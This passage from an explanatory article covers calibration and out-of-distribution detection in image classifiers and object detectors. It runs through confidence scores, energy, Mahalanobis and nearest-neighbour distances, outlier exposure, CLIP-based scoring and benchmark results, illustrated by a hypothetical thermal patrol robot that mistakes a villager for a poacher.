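|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew, with every method Ovadia and colleagues tested. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar and slightly distorted images but much less well on strongly distorted ones. Ensembles held up best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so the ensembles' advantage did not come just from their size. Variational inference did best on distorted handwritten digits but was hard to get working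 on larger tasks.

### Newer vision models

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three recent networks were instead underconfident on familiar ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2 per cent of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older and less accurate design. On a newly collected set of similar photographs, the recent networks' ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while that of the older ones rose. The shift still raised confidence relative to accuracy, but in the recent networks this partly cancelled their initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling, tuned on familiar images, could remove the underconfidence that offset the shift. Under the strongest distortions, it raised the ECE of one recent network, EVA, by 0.034.

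The improvement did not carry over to a specialised task. When Hekler and colleagues trained the networks further on about 10,000 images of skin lesions, calibration again got worse as distortion increased, even for the recent designs. They attribute the earlier robustness to training on vast amounts of similar data. A thermal patrol robot is closer to the skin-lesion case, since its developers would also adapt a general network using a fairly small set of unusual images.

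For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models and tested them on real changes in conditions, including wildlife cameras in new places. Models that started from large pre-trained networks were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of three improved calibration further. For single models, including some photographs of unrelated textures when fitting the correction to their confidence scores also helped. But methods that improved calibration in new conditions often made it worse in familiar ones.

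Results on satellite and aerial images are less encouraging. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that produce feature vectors, under simulated cloud and sensor faults. On two datasets of ordinary colour images in clear conditions, encoders trained on views from above had an ECE of 0.023, and those trained on general photographs had an ECE of 0.024. Under moderate cloud these rose to 0.44 and 0.25, so specialised training had made overconfidence worse. At the highest cloud level, average accuracy was only 0.15 and the models were still overconfident. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could compensate for the damage.

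The results on ensembles may conflict because the researchers built the ensembles differently. Lehmann and colleagues kept each encoder's weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, so the members of an ensemble received the same feature vectors. Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained models, often with different designs. In the 2019 tests, too, using dropout only in the last layer produced less uncertainty about unfamiliar data than using it throughout the network. If wet cloth makes the woman's feature vector resemble a poacher's, classifiers that all receive that vector will probably all label her a poacher.

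### When every network makes the same mistake

Fully separate networks can also agree and be wrong. Suppose each of five networks mislabels one person in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all five would mislabel only one person in 100,000. But if they all make the same mistakes, all five mislabel one person in ten, and the ensemble is no better than one network.

Networks trained on the robot's footage would tend to make the same mistakes. If every upright figure with a thin dark line across it in that footage was a poacher, any network that fits the footage well is likely to have learned that rule, whatever its starting weights. The networks would also have the same three labels, so none of them could output "villager". A Bayesian neural network has the same limitation, because it scores each setting of the weights by how well it fits the same footage and labels.

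Ovadia and colleagues found a case of this in genetics. They trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them with sequences from 60 other classes mixed in. Even with ensembles, which did best, fewer than 65 per cent of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

Training more networks on the robot's dry-season footage would therefore probably not reveal the mistake about the woman. A network trained on footage from a reserve where villagers walk past every day might classify her differently from the others, because its examples would include people carrying poles who were not poachers.

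## Scores that flag an unfamiliar input

Developers can add a separate score for how unlike the training data an input is, instead of trying to correct the classifier's confidence. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would not produce anything like it, and in-distribution otherwise. With an OOD score, the robot could send "poacher, 0.976" along with a warning that the classifier was trained on few or no similar figures.

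### Setting the threshold

Nearly all of these methods follow the same procedure. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, write it as a score S(x) for the input x and a threshold τ:

flag x as OOD if S(x) > τ

To set the threshold τ, developers need familiar images that they did not use for training, because a network usually fits its training images more closely than new ones. Suppose the robot's developers hold back 1,000 boxes from dry-season nights, compute the score of each and sort them from most to least familiar. If they put τ just above the 950th score, the system will wrongly flag about 5 per cent of familiar boxes. The threshold alone doesn't determine how many unfamiliar inputs the system will flag, because that also depends on how far their scores overlap with those of familiar ones.

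The flagged 5 per cent can also be split unevenly between animals and people. If the held-back boxes show 900 animals, 50 rangers and 50 poachers, the 50 flagged boxes could show 20 animals and 30 people. The system would then flag about 2 per cent of familiar animals and 30 per cent of familiar people.

Some researchers use unfamiliar images to set the threshold as well. Muthivhi and colleagues trained classifiers on Africa's "Big Five" (buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino) and tested whether various scores could flag six other species. For the methods that needed a threshold, they chose the one that maximised Youden's J, which is the share of familiar images correctly accepted plus the share of unfamiliar images correctly flagged, minus 1. They made this choice using 30 per cent of their images of the six other species, so the thresholds suited species that also appeared in the test.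 A reserve could set thresholds this way only for kinds of visitor it had already thought of.

### Scores from the logits

The oldest common score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, uses the largest softmax score. If the OOD score S(x) is 1 minus that number, the woman's OOD score is 0.024. The largest softmax score tends to be higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, but the method fails whenever the network gives an unfamiliar image a high score.

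A later variant uses the largest logit instead, which keeps the overall level of the logits. So does the energy score, which Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020):

E(x) = −log Σ exp(logit)

The sum runs over all classes, and the logarithm is natural. A low energy means the image is familiar. The table compares the woman with an invented poacher on a dry night.

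| Figure | Logits (animal, ranger, poacher) | Poacher softmax | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 1, 2, 6 | 0.976 | 6 | −6.02 |
| A poacher on a dry night | 7, 8, 12 | 0.976 | 12 | −12.02 |

Softmax cannot tell these two apart, but energy can. If 95 per cent of the held-back boxes have an energy below −8.5, the system flags the woman and accepts the poacher. The connection between the scores shows what softmax discards:

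log(largest softmax score) = largest logit + energy

This is 6 − 6.02 for the woman and 12 − 12.02 for the poacher. Both equal −0.02 because the difference in level cancels. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* gives a real example with a familiar image and a photograph of a house number. Their softmax scores were 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Familiar images tend to have low energy because each training step raises the logit of the labelled class and lowers the others by the same total. The largest logit dominates the sum, so if training moves an image's logits from 0, 0 and 0 to −3, −3 and 6, its energy falls from −1.10 to −6.00.

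An unfamiliar image can have low energy too. In the earlier example of an input moving further from the training data, the logits grew to 2, 4 and 12. That gives an energy of −12.00, almost the same as the poacher's, so the energy score would not flag an input that resembles nothing in the training footage.

Other methods change the network's calculation before computing such a score. ODIN, from 2018, divides the logits by a temperature and alters the input slightly, which requires extra passes through the network. ReAct, from 2021, caps the values in the feature vector, because unfamiliar images sometimes produce a few very large ones. If the poacher logit is the sum of three features, a vector of 1, 9 and 2 gives a logit of 12. Capping every value at 3 lowers that logit to 6, while a familiar vector of 3, 3 and 3 keeps its logit of 9.

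These methods depend on how a particular network behaves. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) found that two methods that rescale features did very well on one standard network design but did not consistently keep that advantage on others.

### Distances between feature vectors

A feature vector usually contains more information than the logits computed from it, so another group of methods measures how far a new image's vector lies from those of the training images. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have a clear meaning. Suppose the robot's vectors have only two numbers. One rises as a figure stands more upright, and the other as its outline becomes more broken.

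The training footage contains four poachers. Two are crouching, with vectors (4, 2.5) and (4, 3.5), and two are walking, with vectors (8, 2.5) and (8, 3.5). The average of these vectors, called the class mean, is (6, 3). The wet cloth breaks up the woman's outline, so her vector is (7, 5). The table compares her with a new poacher and a stooping villager in dry clothes, on the assumption that the means of the other two classes are much further away.

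| New figure | Vector | Distance to class mean | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to 2nd nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poacher, very upright | (9, 3) | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| The woman | (7, 5) | 2.24 | 4.03 | 2.69 |
| A stooping villager | (6, 3) | 0 | 0 | 2.06 |

The plain distance to the class mean gives both numbers equal weight. It scores the woman as more familiar than the poacher, so any threshold that accepts him also accepts her.

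The Mahalanobis distance, which a team led by Kimin Lee applied to this problem in 2018, takes account of how much each number normally varies. Among the training poachers, uprightness has a standard deviation of 2 and brokenness only 0.5. The woman differs from the mean by 1 and 2, so her distance is

√((1 / 2)² + (2 / 0.5)²) = √16.25 = 4.03

The poacher's difference of 3 is all in uprightness, which varies widely, so his distance is only 1.5. The general formula for a vector z and a class mean μ is

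distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If two numbers with a standard deviation of 1 have a correlation of 0.9, a vector that is 1 above average in both has a squared distance of about 1 from the mean. A vector that is 1 above average in one and 1 below in the other has a squared distance of 20, even though each value is ordinary by itself. The OOD score is the distance to the nearest class mean, usually computed with one covariance matrix shared by all classes.

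*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains that the method assumes feature vectors form a mixture of Gaussian distributions, or bell-shaped clouds. The method can fail when they do not. For example, the stooping villager's vector lies exactly at the poachers' mean, but the training poachers form two separate groups, and none of them is near it.

The nearest-neighbour score avoids this assumption by using the distance from the new vector to its k-th nearest training example. A 2022 method by Sun, Ming and colleagues made it popular for OOD detection. Using a k above 1 prevents a single odd training example from making everything near it look familiar. With k = 2, both villagers score higher than the poacher.

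However, the system has to store and search many training vectors, which Yahiaoui and colleagues note can make it harder to run and update. A Mahalanobis score needs only the class means and the covariance matrix.

A distance score cannot flag a difference that the network has discarded. The robot's network is trained to separate animals, rangers and poachers, and a broken outline may not help with that. If the network discarded the broken outline, the woman's vector might be (8, 3) instead of (7, 5), and she would score as more familiar than the new poacher on all three measures in the table.

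### Accepting only what two methods agree on

Muthivhi and colleagues propose a rule that uses class means without a threshold. The classifier gives the image a label from its logits, and a second program gives it the label of the nearest class mean. The system accepts the image only if the two match:

accept x if classifier label = class c with the smallest ‖z − μ_c‖

The two programs divide the feature space differently, so they are more likely to disagree about images near the boundary between classes. Disagreement can therefore be a sign that an image fits neither class well.

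The rule accepts an image if the classifier's label matches the nearest mean, however far away that mean is. It accepts the woman because the classifier labels her a poacher and the poachers' mean is the closest to her vector. It would also accept a vector a thousand times further away if both methods still chose "poacher". Because the rule has no threshold, an operator can't adjust how many familiar images it rejects. With the best of the networks tested, the rule correctly rejected 88.7 per cent of images of other species, but cut the share of elephants labelled correctly from 90.4 to 69.9 per cent.

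One variant replaces the nearest mean with a vote among the 50 nearest examples. Another replaces the yes-or-no answer with a graded agreement score, so an operator can again set a threshold. The agreement score depends on how similar the two methods' scores are across all the classes and on how strongly they favour one class.

### Training with outliers

Developers can also show the network examples of what it should not recognise. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, they add images that belong to none of the classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes how training then pushes the softmax scores of these outliers towards being equal. With three classes, the extra loss for each outlier is

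−(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃) / 3

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are its softmax scores. If an outlier gets the woman's scores, the loss is 3.02. If each score is a third, the loss is 1.10, the lowest possible value.

A related method trains on energy instead, penalising familiar images whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. If the limit for outliers is −5 and an outlier has an energy of −6.02, the penalty is the square of the difference, about 1.04. Training then raises that outlier's energy, which widens the energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

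A network trained on outliers may learn to recognise only those outliers. For example, the network that Hein and colleagues tested was no longer confident about noise after training on it, but was as confident as before about photographs of unfamiliar objects. If the robot's developers used pictures of tourists with rucksacks as outliers, the network might become less confident about rucksacks but remain confident about a woman with a pole.

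Developers who have no suitable outliers can synthesise them. VOS, which Du, Wang and colleagues published in 2022, is a method for object detectors that creates "virtual outliers" as feature vectors instead of images. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the vectors of each class and draws points from the low-probability edge of that distribution. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes how a branch of the detector learns to separate these points from real objects while the rest learns to locate and label the objects.

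In the two-number example, a virtual outlier might land at (6, 5), close to the woman. Training on it could lead the detector to flag her vector as unfamiliar. A virtual outlier is unlikely to land at (6, 3), where the stooping villager is, because a single Gaussian distribution treats the centre of the class as its most typical point.

The benefit may also be smaller than it first appeared. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, cite an analysis in which most of VOS's advantage disappeared when the familiar and unfamiliar objects came from the same collection of images. Part of the earlier gain may therefore have come from recognising differences between collections, such as photographic style, rather than new objects.

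### Comparing an image with named classes

Image-and-text models let users describe unfamiliar classes in words. CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021, learned from pictures paired with captions. One network turns a picture into a vector, another does the same for text, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together. The cosine similarity of two vectors, which depends only on the angle between them, measures how well a picture fits a description.

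To score a new image, a program compares it with the name of each known class. Suppose the woman's image has a similarity of 0.26 to "a poacher", 0.24 to "a ranger" and 0.18 to "an animal". CLIP multiplies these values by about 100 before applying softmax, so the poacher score is 0.88. Like any softmax score, it measures only how well the image matches one listed name relative to the others.

The program can add names from outside the known classes and measure their share of the total score. If the image has a similarity of 0.29 to "a villager carrying firewood", the three known classes together get only 0.05 of the total, and the system flags the image. No one needs to collect pictures of villagers or retrain the network.

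But someone has to think of a suitable name or choose a list broad enough to include one. CLIP also learned mostly from ordinary pictures, so its similarity scores may be unreliable for thermal images. It can match the word "poacher" only to the kinds of pictures that people have captioned with that word.

### Scoring the boxes of an object detector

The scores described so far apply to a whole image, but the robot's detector may find several things in one image, so each box needs its own score. An antelope could be familiar while the woman in the same image is not.

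*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes how to add such scores to existing detectors. A detector typically proposes about 1,000 boxes. It discards those with low confidence, and many designs then remove overlapping boxes that appear to show the same object. A program computes an OOD score for each remaining box from its logits or feature vector. The threshold again lets 95 per cent of familiar boxes pass. Some detectors do not support every score. Montoya and colleagues could use only logit-based scores with YOLOv8, because it has no final feature vector that clearly belongs to one object.

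Only objects that the detector has drawn a box around get an OOD score. Montoya and colleagues examined a widely used test in which a detector trained on road scenes receives pictures of other things. In one set of images, 59 per cent had no box above the confidence threshold, so the published results came from the other 41 per cent. If the robot draws no box around a villager behind a bush, it sends neither an alarm nor a warning that something is unfamiliar.

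Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would produce more boxes to score, but also more boxes around rocks and branches. A score for the whole image, such as one from the autoencoder that Nikolov and colleagues used at the harbour in Aalborg, could flag a wet dawn as unusual even if the detector found nobody. It would not show where the person was.

Distance scores can also vary with features of a box that have nothing to do with its contents, such as its size. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with familiar objects whose scores average 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Unfamiliar objects score 2 higher in each size. If half the boxes are small, a single threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar boxes must be about 11.3. In small boxes, it flags 10 per cent of familiar objects and about 76 per cent of unfamiliar ones, but in large boxes it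 flags practically none of either. With a separate threshold for each size, the system flags 5 per cent of familiar objects and about 64 per cent of unfamiliar ones in both sizes.

The method that Lee and colleagues propose, PLUM, sorts boxes into groups by four levels of size and by whether they touch the edge of the image. A box at the edge may show only part of an object. PLUM then scores each box in four steps:

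1. It averages the feature map inside the box and scales the resulting vector to a length of 1.
2. It computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.
3. It corrects for any remaining effect of the box's area.
4. It ranks the result against familiar boxes in the same group.

If the group has n familiar boxes and m of them look at least as strange as the new one, the rank is

u = (1 + m) / (n + 1)

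If 19 of 999 familiar boxes are at least as strange as the new box, u is 0.02, and a system that flags anything below 0.05 flags the new box. In a real example, a detector labelled a giraffe a horse with a confidence of 0.96. PLUM gave the giraffe a rank of 0.002, compared with 0.92 for an actual horse.

On a set of road scenes, ranking all boxes together at the 5 per cent level flagged between 0 and 36.6 per cent of familiar objects, depending on the group. PLUM narrowed the range to between 2.6 and 5.8 per cent. This could keep the patrol robot from flagging a ranger as unfamiliar merely because she is far away.

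Lee and colleagues also tested the score on different layers of the network. It worked best on the last layer before those built specifically to locate and label the known classes, and much worse on the later layers from which the detector computes its logits. This fits the idea that a network can lose information about unfamiliar objects in the layers that classify familiar ones. Even with the best layer, PLUM accepted a zebra that looked like a horse.

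The ranking keeps false flags at the chosen rate only if the reference boxes and the new ones come from the same conditions. PLUM takes its reference boxes from the detector's training images, which may look more familiar to the detector than new images of the same things. The robot's reference boxes would come from dry-season nights, so on a wet dawn it might flag rangers as well as the woman.

### Ranges, diversity and kinds of novelty

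Several methods from 2026 try to describe the training data more fully without storing all of it. Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, by Yahiaoui and colleagues, records the range of each number in the feature vectors. These ranges form a box in feature space, unrelated to the rectangles that an object detector draws.

A single box around the four training poachers would run from 4 to 8 for uprightness and from 2.5 to 3.5 for brokenness, so it would contain the stooping villager at (6, 3). The method therefore divides each class into clusters of similar examples and draws a box around each cluster. The villager is then outside both the box for crouching poachers and the box for walking poachers.

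One version of the score counts how many numbers fall outside their range, and another adds up how far outside they are. The woman's two numbers fall outside the walking box by 1 and 1.5, so her scores are 2 and 2.5. For each class, the method uses the cluster that gives the lowest score. It can then average these scores across classes, weighted by softmax score, in case the classifier has chosen the wrong class.

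The real method also uses the network's earlier layers. For each channel, which detects one type of pattern, it records the lowest and highest response and the share of the image in which the channel is active. These summaries change little when an object moves within the image. They take up little space, and an operator can update them by widening a range or adding a box.

Pasarkar and Dieng measure novelty by how much an input would add to the diversity of a class. Their score builds on the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different items a set contains. For N feature vectors, one version is

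Vendi score = N² / (sum of all squared cosine similarities)

The sum covers every ordered pair, including each vector with itself. Two identical vectors have a score of 4/4 = 1, so they count as one item. Adding a third identical vector leaves the score at 1. Adding one at right angles to the first two instead raises it to 9/5 = 1.8, and adding one with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to them raises it to 1.19. The new vector's novelty is the change in the logarithm of the Vendi score, which is 0, 0.59 and 0.17 respectively.

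The full method computes this change for the most probable classes, adjusts for class size and gives more weight to classes with higher softmax scores. It can also subtract the input's novelty relative to the whole training set, although this does not always help. To save time, the method keeps only the main direction of each class's vectors. In one test it took 0.78 milliseconds per image, including the time to run the classifier, compared with 64.66 for a Mahalanobis-based method, a difference that could matter for a robot with a small computer.

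Pasarkar and Dieng chose the settings automatically, using images of random noise in place of unfamiliar inputs. This avoids tuning the method on the test images, but they acknowledge that noise may not resemble what a system encounters in use. Settings that separate noise from poachers may not be the best for separating villagers from poachers.

A single score also can't show why an input is unfamiliar. A ranger in a rain cape and a villager with firewood could both have a Mahalanobis distance of 4, but the developers would need more footage of an existing class for the ranger and a new class for the villager. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that, under mild conditions, different kinds of unfamiliar input can produce exactly the same distribution of any single score, in which case no threshold on that score could tell them apart.

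The DISC method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from familiar images. DISC adds noise to a new image at several strengths, and the model estimates the clean image from each noisy version. DISC then compares the noisy and cleaned versions using several measures, including differences in pixels, local structure and texture. Wrong textures and unfamiliar shapes may stand out at different noise levels. The measurements form a trajectory, which a standard outlier detector can use to flag the image.

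A classifier trained on labelled examples of these trajectories can also tell kinds of novelty apart. In a test based on CIFAR-10, the kinds included flipped images, images with black pixels, butterflies and handwritten digits, and the classifier was right 71 per cent of the time. A classifier that combined ten ordinary OOD scores did equally well, so the improvement over a single score in this test did not require a diffusion model. On ImageNet, however, DISC was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the combined scores.

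DISC needs much more computation than an ordinary score because the diffusion model processes each image at several noise levels. The classifier also has to learn each kind of novelty from examples. To distinguish a ranger in a rain cape from a villager with firewood, it would need footage of both, which the developers could also use to retrain the robot's detector.

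## How well novelty detection works, and where it fails

Researchers test novelty scores on images they know to be familiar or unfamiliar to the classifier. The scores usually flag unfamiliar images that look nothing like the training classes, but they often miss those that resemble a training class. The woman gathering firewood resembles the poachers in the robot's training footage, so a novelty score could easily fail to flag her as unfamiliar.

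### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Suppose four familiar boxes have OOD scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, and three unfamiliar boxes have scores of 2, 4 and 6. That makes 12 pairs. The unfamiliar box with a score of 2 beats one familiar box and ties with another, which counts as half. The box with a score of 4 beats three familiar boxes, and the box with a score of 6 beats all four, so

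AUROC = (1.5 + 3 + 4) / 12 = 0.71

FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs, so lower is better. If the threshold accepts 19 of 20 familiar boxes and 4 of 10 unfamiliar ones, FPR95 is 40 per cent, and the system flags the other 6 unfamiliar boxes. "FPR" stands for "false-positive rate", but a false positive here is an unfamiliar input accepted as familiar, not a false alarm about a harmless person.

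AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so an operator can't tell from a good score on either how many of the flags will be right.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

An unfamiliar input is near-OOD if it closely resembles the training classes and far-OOD if it plainly does not. For the robot, a villager is near-OOD and a tractor is far-OOD.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how the standard tests separate near-OOD from far-OOD images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, photographs of other objects are near-OOD, while handwritten digits, house numbers and textures are far-OOD. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that resemblance to them is hard to judge, so the tests group its OOD datasets by how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD images are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet partly by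 definition.

Which test sets count as near also depends on the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used CLIP, the image-and-text model, to measure how far each test set lay from the training images, and sorted the sets into near, middle and far groups. Photos of house numbers were in the middle group for networks trained on CIFAR images but the far group for those trained on TinyImageNet.

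### Ten years of scores on ImageNet

Park and colleagues compared 13 existing scores with their own method, FOLD, on a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet. FOLD measures how sharply the energy score curves around an image's feature vector. The curvature tends to be sharper for unfamiliar images. The results for the 13 existing scores come from a 2023 benchmark. The table compares the largest softmax score, proposed in 2016, with the best result from any score on each set.

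| Unfamiliar images | Group | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, best | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (similar classes) | Near | 0.721 | 0.745 | 74.5% | 73.4% |
| NINCO (hand-checked) | Near | 0.800 | 0.836 | 56.9% | 48.8% |
| iNaturalist (species) | Far | 0.884 | 0.971 | 43.3% | 14.0% |
| Textures | Far | 0.824 | 0.980 | 60.9% | 10.5% |
| OpenImage-O (varied) | Far | 0.849 | 0.934 | 50.1% | 27.8% |

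Newer scores are much better on the far-OOD sets, but on SSB-hard, FPR95 fell by about one percentage point in ten years, and nearly three-quarters of the unfamiliar images are still classified as familiar.

The "best" columns also overstate the performance an operator can expect, because the best method varied between sets and an operator has to choose one method in advance. ViM, which combines logits with the part of a feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data, had an AUROC of 0.980 on textures but only 0.655 on SSB-hard. A version of FOLD had the best AUROC on SSB-hard, but its FPR95 was 76.6 per cent, slightly worse than softmax's. It ranks images better overall than softmax, but lets more unfamiliar ones through at the usual threshold.

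### The best score depends on the network

Changing the network can affect detection more than changing the score. When Park and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 network with RegNet, the energy score's average AUROC across the five sets rose from 0.840 to 0.928. ASH, which removes the weaker values from a network's activations, had the highest average of all the methods on ResNet-50 (0.887) but the lowest on RegNet (0.782).

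Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied this dependence systematically by testing 22 scores on a convolutional network (VGG-13) trained from scratch and a vision transformer adapted from an existing one. They ranked the scores by how many errors would remain as a system answered more cases, rather than by AUROC.

On the convolutional network, the largest-logit and energy scores did best on near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the feature vectors did better as the images became less familiar. The vision transformer did not show this pattern. Its best scores often measured how badly a few main directions of the training data could reconstruct an image's feature vector. On both networks, softmax-based scores were best at finding mistakes on familiar images.

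The researchers suggest that much of the difference comes from neural collapse. During training, each class's feature vectors tend to gather tightly around their mean, and the weights for that class come to point in the same direction as the mean. Scores that compare an image with class means or boundaries work better when this collapse is strong.

The researchers then trained a program on VGG-13 networks to predict, from eight measurements of collapse, which scores would suit a new network. They did not show it any unfamiliar images. For each ResNet-18 network, the program shortlisted about 8 of the 22 scores. The best score on the shortlist came 55 to 80 per cent closer to the ideal choice than the strongest single score used everywhere.

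That comparison favours the shortlist, because it counts only the best of its roughly eight scores, and an operator would still have to pick one. The program's shortlist beat random shortlists of the same size by about 36 per cent for near and middle images and 65 per cent for far ones. Random shortlists did about as well as the program's on vision transformers and on a set of ImageNet networks.

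Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that their results may not apply to object detection, which is the robot's task. Montoya and colleagues found that tests of object detectors leave out images in which the detector draws no box.

### Africa's Big Five

The wildlife study by Muthivhi and colleagues is closer to the robot's setting. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise the Big Five, splitting about 132,000 images between training, validation and testing. The unfamiliar species were impala, zebra, cheetah, giraffe, wildebeest and hippo, with 5,000 images each.

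The researchers chose most of the unfamiliar species because they can look like the familiar ones. In some light, the patterns of a cheetah or giraffe resemble a leopard's, and a wildebeest can have an outline like a buffalo's. A separate program had already found and cropped each animal, so the test didn't measure whether a detector would find it. The researchers grouped similar images so that near-copies would not appear in both the training and test sets.

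They took four pretrained networks, kept their weights fixed and trained a small classifier on the feature vectors from each. SpeciesNet, MegaClassifier and BioClip had been trained on images of animals or other living things, and the fourth on ImageNet's general photographs. The table gives the AUROC of five of the 17 scores they tested.

| Score | SpeciesNet | MegaClassifier | BioClip | ImageNet |
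|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax score | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.635 | 0.744 |
| Energy | 0.537 | 0.531 | 0.694 | 0.751 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.557 | 0.607 | 0.659 | 0.737 |
| Agreement with class means | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.651 | 0.801 |
| GROOD | 0.544 | 0.597 | 0.693 | 0.824 |

GROOD, which combines the classifier's output with information from the feature vectors, did best. The paper's text gives the energy method's 0.751 as the highest AUROC, but three scores in its results table are higher. Even GROOD scored a familiar animal as more novel than an unfamiliar one in about 18 of every 100 random pairs.

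With SpeciesNet, all 17 scores were between 0.475 and 0.588, little better than guessing. The classifier built on SpeciesNet's features also labelled only 8.4 per cent of lions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the ImageNet version. If the features barely separate the known species, they give a score little information for detecting anything unfamiliar. SpeciesNet itself can name about 2,000 kinds of animal, so the fault may lie in how its features were reused.

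The unfamiliar species were new to the small classifiers but not necessarily to the networks that produced the feature vectors. ImageNet includes zebras, cheetahs, hippos and impalas, which may have helped the network trained on it produce distinctive feature vectors for them. The robot's network may have had no thermal images of villagers in its training data. The study also used camera-trap images of animals, not thermal images of people, so it can't show how well the same scores would separate villagers from poachers.

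### Do the scores answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores will not solve the problem, because neither logit-based nor feature-based scores measure whether an image came from a different distribution. Logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels to choose, and feature-based scores measure whether the image's feature vector lies far from those of the training images.

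In one experiment, a network learned to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two animals' feature vectors overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The robot's training may likewise not have required its network to distinguish villagers from poachers.

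A network's choice of label can also be highly uncertain for familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects that the network could name. Li and colleagues found that the logit-based scores separated such photographs from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The robot might likewise give a distant ranger with a barely visible rifle a high OOD score because the image is ambiguous, even though the training footage contains many rangers like him.

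To see how well any feature-based score could do, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the feature vectors of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real system could not do. The classifier still confused some of the images. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on a difficult set was below 0.95. They call this error irreducible, but their classifier could only draw a flat boundary. A curved one might have separated some of the images it confused.

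A score can also fail to use the right information even when the feature vectors contain it. When the researchers restricted the Mahalanobis score to the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, its AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar set made the score worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

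Li and colleagues also tested several common remedies:

- **An extra class for everything else.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. A robot with tourists and vehicles in its "other" class might still label the woman a poacher.
- **Training with outliers.** This improved detection on most sets of new objects, but lowered accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered images of familiar ones. A robot trained this way might become worse at recognising a ranger in the rain.
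- **Measuring uncertainty about the weights.** With enough familiar footage, this uncertainty shrinks almost to nothing, although villagers can still appear. In a test with three classes, the method became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training data grew.

Another remedy is to model how common each kind of image is in the training data and flag the rare ones. But the rarest images are not always the most likely to be unfamiliar. Suppose the robot meets 9,000 people of the kinds in its training footage and 1,000 villagers. In the first group, 180 walk upright with a pole and 9 crawl. Among the villagers, 400 walk upright with a pole and 1 crawls. A score based on rarity flags the crawling people first, although only 10 per cent of them are villagers, compared with 69 per cent of those with a pole.

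By Bayes' rule, what matters is a ratio:

P(unfamiliar | x) / P(familiar | x) = [P(x | unfamiliar) / P(x | familiar)] × [P(unfamiliar) / P(familiar)]

The training footage gives information only about P(x | familiar), and Li and colleagues show that modelling this term more accurately can make detection worse. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar values flags anything far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, flags only high values and gets 0.921. It does better because the unfamiliar values happen to be high, which the familiar data alone could not have revealed.

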